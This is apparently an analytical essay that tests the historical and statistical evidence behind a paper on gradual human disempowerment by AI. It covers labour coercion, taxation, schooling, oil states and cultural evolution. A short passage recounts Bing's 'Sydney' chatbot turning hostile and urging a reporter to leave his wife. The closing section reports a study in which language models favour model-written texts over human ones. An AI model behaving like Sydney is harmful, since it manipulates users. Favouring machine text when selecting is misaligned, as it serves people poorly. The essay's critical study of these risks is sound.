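
Here σ is the cost of repression, y(A) and y(D) are how well the group does each year under autocracy and under democracy, and β is how much it values next year compared with this year. Suppose the group would be two units a year worse off under democracy and β is 0.9, which makes the right-hand side 20. The group shares power if repression costs 30 units, but uses force if surveillance software and autonomous weapons reduce that cost to 10.

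AI could also discourage people from revolting. In the model, they revolt only if they are confident enough that the government is vulnerable. If a well-timed revolt becomes half as likely to succeed, they need to be twice as confident. Once the required confidence exceeds 100%, they never revolt, and the rulers no longer have to offer them anything.

On this account, people have influence because they are dangerous, and a government that no longer needed anybody's work could still fear a crowd. The influence people have from being dangerous and the influence they have from being useful may therefore disappear at different times. The vote might survive full automation of the economy if soldiers and police officers were still human.

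### Workers after the Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1346 and 1353, which made workers scarce. If being needed protects people, the survivors should have gained. In western Europe they did, with the decline of serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's estate and made them work for him. In eastern Europe, however, landlords later strengthened serfdom, in what historians call the second serfdom.

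In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that a scarcity of workers encourages serfdom and slavery, because landowners gain more from forcing people to work when wages would otherwise be high. According to *Contagious Coercion*, the historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that western Europe, like eastern Europe, had lost a large share of its population to the plague but had moved away from serfdom.

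The model in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) allows for both outcomes. An employer can spend money on coercion, which they call "guns". This includes hiring guards, confiscating workers' identity papers and paying for friendly judges. A worker who refuses the job receives whatever she could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do to her. The more harm he can threaten, the worse the terms she will accept.

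In this model, a shortage of workers affects coercion in two opposing ways. Less grain reaches the market and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and coercion becomes more profitable. But other employers are also short of workers and offer more to anyone who escapes, which makes coercion less profitable. The shortage increases coercion if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it raises what they could earn elsewhere.

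Suppose a peasant's yearly output sells for 10 silver coins and she could earn 6 in the nearest town. After a plague, her output sells for 13. If she could now earn 11 in town, the gap between what her output sells for and what she could earn there has shrunk from 4 coins to 2, and her lord has less reason to coerce her. If she could earn only 7, the gap has grown to 6, and he has more reason to coerce her. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the first case. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand for its grain probably kept prices high.

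The explanation was plausible but was proposed after the outcome was known. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) provides a more direct test, using plague outbreaks in the Baltic region. Labour scarcity there substantially increased coercion, especially where peasants had few alternatives and landlords faced little competition for workers. Coercion also reduced education and led more people to migrate.

Western employers also tried to prevent workers from benefiting. England's Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level and punish people who left their employers early. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research on the Master and Servant Acts, under which employers in nineteenth-century Britain could prosecute workers for breaking their contracts. The research found evidence that greater demand for labour still encouraged coercion.

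The paper's idea of implicit alignment therefore needs qualifying, because a landlord who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive but also a reason to stop them leaving. In the Caribbean, Europeans introduced slavery to islands whose population had collapsed early in colonisation, and depending on enslaved people's labour did not make the planters respect their wishes. Peasants in western Europe gained because several employers needed them and had to compete for them.

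Full automation would remove both the reason to coerce workers and the source of their bargaining power. If a machine could produce the grain for one coin, a lord would have little to gain by forcing a peasant to produce it. That would help people in forced labour, who numbered over 12.3 million by the International Labour Organization estimate that Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite. But the town would have no use for the peasant's work either, so she would need another way to get food.

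### Taxpayers and assemblies

Collecting taxes by force is expensive. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi described much tax payment as "quasi-voluntary": people choose to pay, although the state will punish those it catches not paying. They are more willing to pay if they believe the government will keep its promises and other people are paying too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Levi to support their claim that even basic functions of democratic states depend on widespread cooperation.

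England is the standard example of how a ruler's need for money can give other people power. Medieval kings could rarely pay for a war out of their own income, so they asked assemblies for taxes, and the assemblies asked for concessions in return. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629, raising money partly by extending a levy for warships, traditionally paid by coastal areas, to inland counties. In 1640 he couldn't afford the army he needed to fight the Scots, so he had to summon Parliament. Parliament used the opportunity to limit his powers, and civil war followed two years later.

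The Bill of Rights of 1689 confirmed that the crown could not raise taxes without Parliament's consent. Revenue then roughly doubled during the war of the 1690s, probably in part because people with property had more control over how the government spent their money. Reviewing research on this wider process in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman describe new ways of raising money and growing state capacity as a key part of how Europeans gained their advantage in violence.

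Other rulers needed money just as badly but made fewer concessions to get it. France fought many of the same wars, but its national assembly, the Estates General, did not meet between 1614 and 1789. The crown borrowed, sold public offices, and put much of the tax burden on people too weak to refuse. It called the assembly again only when it was nearly bankrupt. A ruler's need for revenue helped taxpayers mainly when they could act together to withhold it.

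These bargains also mostly benefited the people who took part in them. Only a small minority of English adults could vote for the Parliament of 1689. Poland's nobles had one of the most powerful assemblies in Europe, and they used their position to keep their peasants in serfdom. If history is a guide, a government that depends on company profits for its revenue will bargain mainly with the companies.

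The Dutch Republic shows that a state can stop depending on its citizens in one way without becoming a tyranny. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that about half of its soldiers in the seventeenth century were foreigners. It could fight large wars without conscripting its own people. But it still had to pay those soldiers, and the merchants who provided much of the money had seats in the town councils and provincial assemblies, so their wealth gave them political influence that did not depend on military service.

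### Why rulers built schools

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that even mass education came from states' dependence on their people. An economy needs workers who can read, and an army needs soldiers who can follow written orders and believe in the cause. One study they cite in support, a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, has a rather different main finding.

There is some evidence for the military part of the explanation. In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014) studied 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. The share of a country's population in primary school was about a tenth of a standard deviation higher when the country had a military rival. Autocracies had higher enrolment than democracies facing the same level of threat. The 2014 draft presents the results as evidence that rivalry causes investment in education, but the abstract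 of the published version (2019) reports only an association.

Japan is one of their main examples. Its leaders feared the Western powers and made elementary school compulsory in 1872. Enrolment rose from 28% of school-age children in 1873 to 98% in 1910. Many parents did not see compulsory schooling as a benefit. Taxpayers rioted, and crowds destroyed at least 2,000 schools, close to a tenth of the total.

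Paglayan argues that rulers often built schools because they feared their own people. She collected enrolment figures for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 2015, and could study a civil war in 23 of them. In the 12 countries that were not democracies at the time, about 20% of children were in primary school before the war. Twenty years after the war began, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than she would have expected without it.

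These countries may have differed from peaceful ones in other ways, so she also examined Chile, where the government defeated a rebellion in 1859. A month after the war ended, President Montt told Congress that the country urgently needed schools to correct the bad habits of the masses. Congress passed a national education law the next year, and official textbooks taught children that subjects must obey. The government then expanded schooling most in Atacama, the mining province that had led the revolt and been hardest to defeat. Paglayan estimates that without the rebellion, Atacama would have had 26% fewer primary schools.

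The expansion does not look like an attempt to satisfy the rebels, since they had wanted the Church to stay out of state affairs and the new curriculum included compulsory Christian doctrine. It does not look like an effort to train miners either. The neighbouring province of Coquimbo, where the rebels had been easy to defeat, also had mines but gained much less.

Econlib's *Obedience School*, a review of Paglayan's later book, quotes a similar example from Prussia. The king worried that educated peasants would leave for the cities, so his advisers proposed a separate rural curriculum that "would prove worthless in getting a city job". In the terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this schooling kept peasants' outside options low.

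Paglayan's research therefore only partly supports the paper. It shows that rulers paid close attention to people who could threaten them, and they might well have spent less on schools if rebellion had been impossible. But it doesn't show that this attention made the state serve people's wishes, since rulers who depended on the masses or feared them sometimes tried to change those wishes instead.

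Her article explains why rulers built schools but doesn't settle how the schools affected people. Children who were taught to read to make them obedient could later read a banned pamphlet. Kulveit and colleagues say that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. If that is right, the state's need for its people may have helped them in ways that rulers neither intended nor wanted.

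The United States was different. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a response to Paglayan's book, points out that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the campaign for public schools was only beginning. Because these voters already had power, they could demand schools for their own children. The American Civil War also did not lead to the kind of state school-building that Paglayan found elsewhere.

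### When the need went away

Being needed by rulers has often helped people, especially when they could withhold what the rulers wanted or take it elsewhere, but it has never guaranteed good treatment. The Soviet Union conscripted its men and depended on its peasants for grain, yet its government let millions of those peasants starve in 1932 and 1933.

People have also gained rights without military service. Britain extended the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it had no conscription. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in the army. Women's work during the First World War may have helped them win the vote in Britain, but the war came too late to explain New Zealand. These cases are a problem for the theory that states grant rights because they need soldiers. They are less of a problem for the paper's broader claim, since women and poor men did much of the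 work in both countries.

Some pensions began as payment for past service. Ingesson and colleagues mention that the first large public pension system in the United States supported Civil War veterans and their families. But in 1908 Britain introduced pensions for poor people over 70 who had paid no contributions and were unlikely to be useful to the state again. Campaigners had persuaded enough voters and politicians that it was shameful to leave old people in the workhouse.

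Nazi Germany shows how dangerous it can be to depend on such attitudes. Its propaganda portrayed disabled people as a burden on the nation, and by August 1941 officials and doctors had murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. Hitler halted that part of the programme after relatives and clergy protested, though staff went on killing patients by other means. The protests may have influenced him partly because the regime was fighting a war and still needed the support of churchgoers and patients' families.

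The decline of the mass army is the best large-scale evidence of what happens to a right after the state has less need for the people who hold it. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". It stopped drafting people two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Many other countries have since reduced military service. *Explaining the worldwide decline in the length of mandatory military service, 1970–2010* links shorter service to smaller armies and to more schooling among young men, among other things. Over the same decades, democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America and much of eastern Europe.

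This is encouraging because it suggests rights can outlast the conditions that helped create them. Once people have the vote, they can use it to defend the vote, and politicians who won office under the existing rules may not want to change them. But governments that no longer needed conscripts still needed people to pay taxes, run the economy and staff the police. AI could reduce all these needs within the same few decades.

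In the Scottish Highlands, clan chiefs had valued their tenants partly as fighting men. After the government defeated the Jacobite rising in 1746, Parliament abolished the chiefs' private courts and their right to demand military service. Over the following century, many landlords evicted tenants to make room for sheep. The tenants' loss of military value was one cause, along with rising wool prices and debt.

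Landlords' behaviour also changed with their need for workers. Around 1800, owners of coastal estates were making large profits from kelp, a seaweed that tenants gathered and burned to make glass and soap. Many of these owners supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. When kelp prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, some began paying for their tenants to leave.

Many of the people who left the Highlands found work in Glasgow's factories or on farms in Canada. However badly their landlords treated them, their labour was still useful elsewhere, so even this case can't show what happens when nobody needs people's labour.

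## Country statistics and field experiments on oil money and taxes

Some oil-rich countries collect very little tax from their people. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as an existing example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens.

A rent, in this sense, is income well above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Hazem Beblawi, who edited *The Rentier State* (1987) with Giacomo Luciani, proposed a widely used definition of a rentier state as one where foreigners pay the rents, the government receives them directly, and only a few people help produce them, while everyone else distributes or spends them. Oil exporters usually fit this definition. Coffee exporters usually don't, because growing coffee takes a lot of labour and most of the money goes to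 private farmers and traders.

AI profits would fit one part of the definition very well, since a few thousand engineers and some data centers might bring in much of a country's income. They would fit the other parts less well, because many of the customers would be domestic and the money would reach companies before the government.

Kulveit and colleagues take two ideas from this literature: that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that a government with plenty of money to hand out can keep the army and the elite loyal. The two ideas need separate evidence, because oil money could buy the generals' loyalty even if untaxed citizens cared about politics as much as anyone else.

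### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Most earlier work consisted of case studies from the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, whether or not it had oil. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether its fuel exports, as a share of the economy, helped predict its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and events that affected the whole world in a given year.

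He found that oil was associated with less democracy. In 1995 fuel exports were worth about 45% of the economy in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, and his model implied that this much oil would lower a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. The result held outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, as one would expect from Beblawi's definition.

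Ross also looked for reasons for oil's apparent effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and including these taxes in the model reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%. This partly supports the idea that taxation makes people demand a say, but the link faded when he measured taxes two or three years before the democracy score instead of one. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, although they did not have more soldiers.

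Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he gave each country its own baseline. This method, called *fixed effects*, removes lasting differences between countries and leaves only the changes within each one.

Comparing countries and following one country over time can give different answers about oil's effect on democracy, and either can be wrong. In each of the two invented cases below, one of two countries finds oil. The figures are democracy scores out of 10, before and after the discovery.

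| | Oil country | Country without oil | Comparing them afterwards | Following the oil country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil has no effect | 2, then 2 | 7, then 7 | Oil country is 5 lower | No change |
| Oil prevents reform | 2, then 3 | 2, then 7 | Oil country is 4 lower | Rises by 1 |

If oil has no effect, someone who compares the two countries will wrongly blame oil for a dictatorship that already existed. If oil prevents reform, someone who follows only the oil country will think oil helped slightly, because that country's score rose. Comparing the two countries' changes gives the right answer in both cases, unless something else made them diverge at the same time.

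Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, were worried about wrongly blaming oil, because unmeasured differences between countries might explain both why a country relies on oil and why it is a dictatorship. They therefore assembled data going back as far as 1800 and followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in eight of these countries and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also studied 163 countries together, using fixed effects, and again found no sign that oil harmed democracy, while in many of their tests it looked beneficial.

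### Who received the money

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that the study of 53 countries had no comparison group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. After 1980, countries without significant oil production moved from autocracy to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

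The 163-country study did include countries without oil, but Andersen and Ross thought it went too far back in time. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the rents until governments renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil affects politics by giving money to governments, data from before the 1970s should show little effect.

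Andersen and Ross therefore allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, while keeping Haber and Menaldo's fixed effects and other controls. They found that oil was associated with less democracy in the later period, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the date chosen for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984.

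Looking for a break after seeing the data makes it easier to find one by chance. Here there was an independent reason to expect one at about that time, which makes the result more convincing, although Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation caused it. They also estimate that even within authoritarian oil producers, where oil should matter most, it explains only about 4.5% of the changes in democracy after 1984.

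If oil affects democracy through the money governments receive, researchers should measure government revenue rather than oil production. Older revenue data were poor and often combined taxes on oil companies with taxes on everyone else. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) used a new dataset from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) that separates the two. Between 1990 and 2010, eighteen countries collected revenue worth at least 13% of national income from sources other than ordinary taxes. Only two, Botswana and Timor-Leste, were democracies on average over the period, even by a generous definition, compared with half of all developing countries.

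Prichard and colleagues then ran several kinds of test on about 155 countries. The table shows their estimates of how much higher a government funded entirely by ordinary taxes scores on democracy, out of 100, than one with no ordinary tax revenue.

| Method | Estimated difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All countries and years together | 4.4 | Yes |
| Fixed effects | 0.3 | No |
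| Changes within countries, predicted from their earlier values | 2.9 | No |
| The same, but also using differences between countries | 18.1 | Yes |
| A separate estimate for each country, then averaged | 14.3 to 16.3 | Yes |

The first four rows give the effect after one year, and the last gives a longer-run relationship. Prichard and colleagues prefer the last two methods because fixed effects give biased estimates when a model also includes the country's previous score, and methods that look only at changes have little variation to analyze when revenue and democracy both change slowly. These are good reasons to give the last two methods more weight. But the fourth estimate implies that a complete switch to taxes would eventually raise a country's score by 144 points on a 100-point scale, so the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size.

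Prichard and colleagues separated tax revenue from other government revenue. In their preferred tests, higher non-tax revenue was associated with less democracy. Higher taxes were associated with more democracy, less democracy or neither, depending on the method. The evidence is therefore better for the idea that oil money strengthens rulers than for the idea that paying taxes makes citizens demand more.

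In the published version of *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) describe their results as the strongest evidence so far that resource wealth harms democracy. They conclude that the effect is long-term and goes beyond stabilising whatever government a country already has. They also find that oil has a larger effect than minerals, because governments are better at turning oil into revenue.

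Other researchers remain unconvinced that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil rents on any of three measures of democracy and freedom. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say there is still no consensus that the effect exists, although they see substantial evidence that large amounts of oil wealth stabilise authoritarian governments. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the effect may exist only in certain times and places. That seems the best reading. Since about 1980, oil revenue has probably helped authoritarian governments survive, but there is much less reason to think it usually turns democracies into dictatorships.

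### When the oil declines

If oil money helps autocrats stay in power, staying in power should get harder as the money runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. The exact year of the peak depends on many separate oil fields and is hard to predict, so leaders are unlikely to have planned around it.

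Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among these countries. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 in those that peaked earlier, though the smaller figure was not statistically significant. This fits the earlier finding that oil mattered more once governments controlled the money.

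The order of events also makes sense. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and was down by about 10% of national income after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. State violence did not increase in response, and after about ten years it fell sharply.

The improvement looks less impressive when compared with countries without oil. Producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind these countries before the peak, and roughly kept pace with them afterwards. Andersen and colleagues are also cautious about causes, since something else could have happened around the same time as the peaks. Still, this is better evidence than a simple comparison between rich oil states and their neighbours, because it shows political change soon after a change in oil money.

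### Norway and Botswana

People who doubt that resource wealth harms democracy often cite Norway and Botswana. Norway has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. Botswana relies heavily on diamonds and has held competitive elections since before independence in 1966. In 1995 it exported more minerals relative to the size of its economy than any other country on Ross's list.

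A common explanation is that these countries had good institutions before they had the money. Norway had a constitution from 1814, and all its men and women could vote by 1913, long before it found its first large oil field in 1969. Botswana was very poor at independence, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit, but its chiefs had long discussed public business with their people in open assemblies. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson have argued that this tradition helped restrain the country's later leaders.

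The statistics give this explanation some support. Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study by researchers at the universities of Sussex and Copenhagen, who followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010. Giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power, but only where democracy was weak. Discoveries of other minerals helped leaders stay in power everywhere, which may be relevant to Botswana, where one party won every election until 2024, when it lost after a slump in diamond sales.

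Venezuela's history is a reason not to rely too much on institutions. The country already had a large oil industry when it became a lasting democracy in 1958, so democracy can begin after oil money arrives. Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democratic government there. But after forty years of elections, Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro still dismantled that democracy.

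Norway is also a poor test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens, because its government has chosen to keep depending on them. It puts its oil revenue in an investment fund and aims to spend only about as much each year as the fund is expected to earn. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and the government needs most of them to have jobs. A country could do something similar with AI revenue while people were still earning wages. But once machines did most of the work, there would be few wages left to tax.

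### What happens when a government starts collecting taxes

Country statistics can't easily show whether paying tax changes how people behave, because governments that tax their citizens differ from other governments in many ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose at random whom to tax.

Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend Of Taxation*, studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Collectors went to only some of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. Most residents had never before registered with the state or been asked to pay a formal tax. In neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6% of property owners paid, compared with 0.1% in those without it.

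The campaign also raised the share of residents who attended a town hall meeting with the government or submitted an evaluation of its work. The share rose by about five percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average person as much as their household earned in a day.

It isn't obvious that people took part because they had paid, since nearly nine in ten had not. Weigel also found that people in the taxed neighbourhoods came to think that the provincial government had more money, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater duty to provide services. The collectors' visits may have convinced them that the government was capable enough to be worth complaining to. If so, a visibly competent government funded by AI profits might get plenty of complaints without taxing anybody.

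ICTD notes in its summary that the experiment doesn't show how people would react to later campaigns, because this was the first tax many of them had faced. It shows even less about what happens when taxes disappear, since people who have voted and complained for generations might keep doing so after the taxes end. The experiment also measured whether people spoke up, and a government can ignore what people say even at a well-attended meeting.

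Other experiments have changed only what people think about the source of public money. In Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java, the political scientist Laura Paler (2013) randomly assigned people to think about either the taxes that funded their local government or its windfall revenue. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to take action against the politicians in charge.

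In survey experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack (2019) found that people demanded about as much accountability for money from oil or foreign aid as for money from taxes. Perhaps they thought of the oil as belonging to the nation, so that a minister who stole oil money was stealing from them. They might not feel the same about the profits of a private AI company.

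Together, the experiments give only weak support to the idea that untaxed people lose interest in politics. Money could strengthen rulers even if that idea is wrong, because a dictator with plenty of it can give raises to the police and jobs to potential rivals, however angry the public is. Experiments of this kind don't test that effect.

### How far AI profits resemble oil

The evidence makes it reasonable to expect AI revenue to help authoritarian governments stay in power. It is a much weaker guide to established democracies. It also can't show what would happen under a government that needed nobody, because oil states still need soldiers, officials and some workers.

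In the 1970s the Shah of Iran's government earned huge sums from oil and spent much of the money on its armed forces. It could do without most people's taxes, but it still needed oil workers and soldiers. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike, and exports stopped. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the government fell. A government with automated industries and autonomous weapons might need neither group, so the analogy with oil understates the danger.

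The comparison with oil also understates how long the problem could last. Oil fields run dry and oil prices crash, which has forced some governments to give their people more say. AI revenue might fall in a recession, but there is no obvious reason for it to run out. People in oil states can also look for work abroad, as the evicted Highlanders did, but that would be much harder if AI had replaced workers everywhere.

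In other ways, the analogy probably makes AI look too dangerous. Much AI revenue will go to rich countries, many of which have been democracies for a long time. Ross estimated the effect of $10 billion in new annual oil exports on a country of 20 million people that had exported none. Within five years, the country would lose 0.93 points on his ten-point democracy scale if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000, partly because oil makes up a smaller share of a richer economy. This is only partly reassuring, because AI might not stay a small share of any economy.

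Oil can also damage the rest of an economy. Oil exports push up the value of the currency, which makes a country's other exports more expensive, and changes in the oil price make budgets hard to plan. These problems may cause some of the bad government in oil states. AI would be more likely to make other industries more productive, at least for their owners.

Governments may also find AI profits harder to control than oil, because a company can shift its profits, staff and copies of its software to another country, which is impossible with an oil field. A government could still seize a data centre, as governments once seized oil wells, or tax the company that owns it. But a government that had to bargain with AI companies would have less freedom than one that owned its oil outright, though the companies might benefit from that limit more than ordinary people would.

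The treatment of workers in the Gulf doesn't fit the paper's theory very well, because in Qatar being a citizen has clearly done more for people than being useful to the economy. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they can't vote and the government can deport them. The economy needs the work of Qatari citizens much less, yet they receive free healthcare and education and often have well-paid government jobs.

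Qatari citizens may be the closest current example of relative disempowerment, since they are among the richest people in the world but have little say in how their country is run. In 2021 they elected most of their legislative council for the first time. Three years later the government held a referendum on abolishing those elections, and by the official count about 90% of voters approved.

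## Culture: the evolutionary argument and experiments with language models

People can want things that reduce their own influence. By the official count, for example, nine in ten Qatari voters agreed to give up their elections. Much of what people want comes from the culture around them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and argue that culture has served people tolerably well partly because it couldn't spread without them.

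### Why ruinous ideas tend to die out

The argument treats culture as something that evolves, an approach that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed mathematically in the 1980s. A *cultural variant* is an idea, practice, belief or value that spreads from one mind to another and competes with other variants. Recipes and conspiracy theories are cultural variants, and the people who hold them are called their hosts.

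Some variants spread because they help their hosts. A village that can settle disputes without bloodshed will probably do better than its neighbours, who may then copy it. Other variants spread more like parasites, such as by frightening people into passing them on. But even a harmful variant needs hosts who are alive and in contact with other people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century. They had no children of their own to teach, so they relied on converts and orphans, and only a handful remain.

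Suppose each believer in some idea persuades three other people a year. If believers stay active for a year, each round of persuasion triples their number. If the idea ruins its believers within three months, because they quit their jobs and cut off their friends, each persuades only 0.75 people on average, and a thousand believers shrink to about 56 after ten rounds. Now suppose the idea is just as ruinous, but AI systems repeat it too and persuade one more person for every two believers. Its spread no longer depends only on the people it ruins, so the average rises to 1.25 and a thousand believers grow to about 9,300 after ten rounds.

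Kulveit and colleagues admit that this limit on harmful culture was always far from perfect. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for roughly a thousand years, but it helped families arrange good marriages, and the communities that practised it survived. Competition between communities is also slow. In 1995 Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that such competition would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread one beneficial practice.

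Modern culture changes much faster than that, so the collapse of badly run communities can't explain why most of it is harmless. Deliberate effort probably explains more. Campaigners largely ended foot-binding within a few decades, partly by getting parents to pledge that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Kulveit and colleagues count education, criticism and content moderation as such deliberate steering. If deliberate effort is the main reason most culture is harmless, the main danger AI poses to culture is that it may weaken people's ability to criticise and organise, and its removal of an evolutionary limit matters less.

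### How AI could change cultural evolution

Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still did the writing, filming and choosing. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued in "Machine Culture" (2023), an article that Kulveit and colleagues cite several times, that intelligent machines are changing all three basic processes of cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) lists some of their examples. AI systems have produced new game strategies and scientific results, chatbots have become a new way to pass on culture, and recommender systems affect what people learn from each other.

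Machine influence on culture does not have to be bad for people. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight participants. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines. The machines found strategies that people usually missed but could easily learn. People decided whether to keep these strategies, and they went on using and teaching them after the machines were gone.

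Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, in which AI replaces people in every cultural role. They expect several pressures to push society that way. Most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from others, but AI can supply a version of both, along with cheap songs and stories made for one person. If most people come to follow the news and keep in touch through AI, anyone who refuses will find it harder to take part. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts. They also think societies lack cultural "antibodies" against AI, the kind of wariness people slowly learned from spam and online radicalisation.

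Once AI systems create, pass on and select much of culture, cultural variants that AI systems can easily process and repeat will have an advantage, whether or not they benefit people. AI could also speed up the search for content people can't resist. An AI system could test thousands of versions of a political story in a day, whereas a newspaper might test two headlines. Kulveit and colleagues expect faster change to produce more extreme ideologies and leave people less time to learn to resist them, even if AI systems are still trying to please human audiences.

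Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney as an early example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile. It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, easily start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of instructions. AI companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent this.

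Sydney is a good example of a character that emerged from one machine and can be reproduced by others, but a weaker example of culture escaping human control. People spread the conversations because they found them funny or alarming, and companies suppressed the character when they wanted to. How easily machines reproduce it may not mean much either, since a chatbot can also imitate Sherlock Holmes after a few lines of instructions.

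Kulveit and colleagues again describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence on the states they live in. Human writers might keep a niche market, or write mainly to please AI readers, as video makers now cater to recommendation algorithms. In the severe outcome, culture changes too fast for people to understand, and AI systems use people as a resource in cultural conflicts that mean little to the people involved. Ideologies hostile to humans could also last longer if machines kept them going.

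### Do language models prefer text by other models?

Kulveit has helped test one part of this argument, the idea that machines might select culture differently from people. He was the last author on *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers gave language models pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other by a model, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The pairs described 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

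The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each wrote texts and chose between texts. For the products, a model first reduced the human advertisement to a plain list of features. The writing model worked from that list, so both advertisements contained much the same facts. The choosing model then had to recommend one product without being told who had written each advertisement. Laurito and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

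The models might have chosen model-written texts because those texts were better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants make the same choices, with six assistants judging each type of item. The table shows how often people and models picked the item that a model had described.

| Item and writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
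| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People mostly preferred the product advertisements written by humans, while models mostly preferred those written by models. This gap between people and models is smaller for papers and films, and it disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. The figures for people are rough because only six people judged each type of item.

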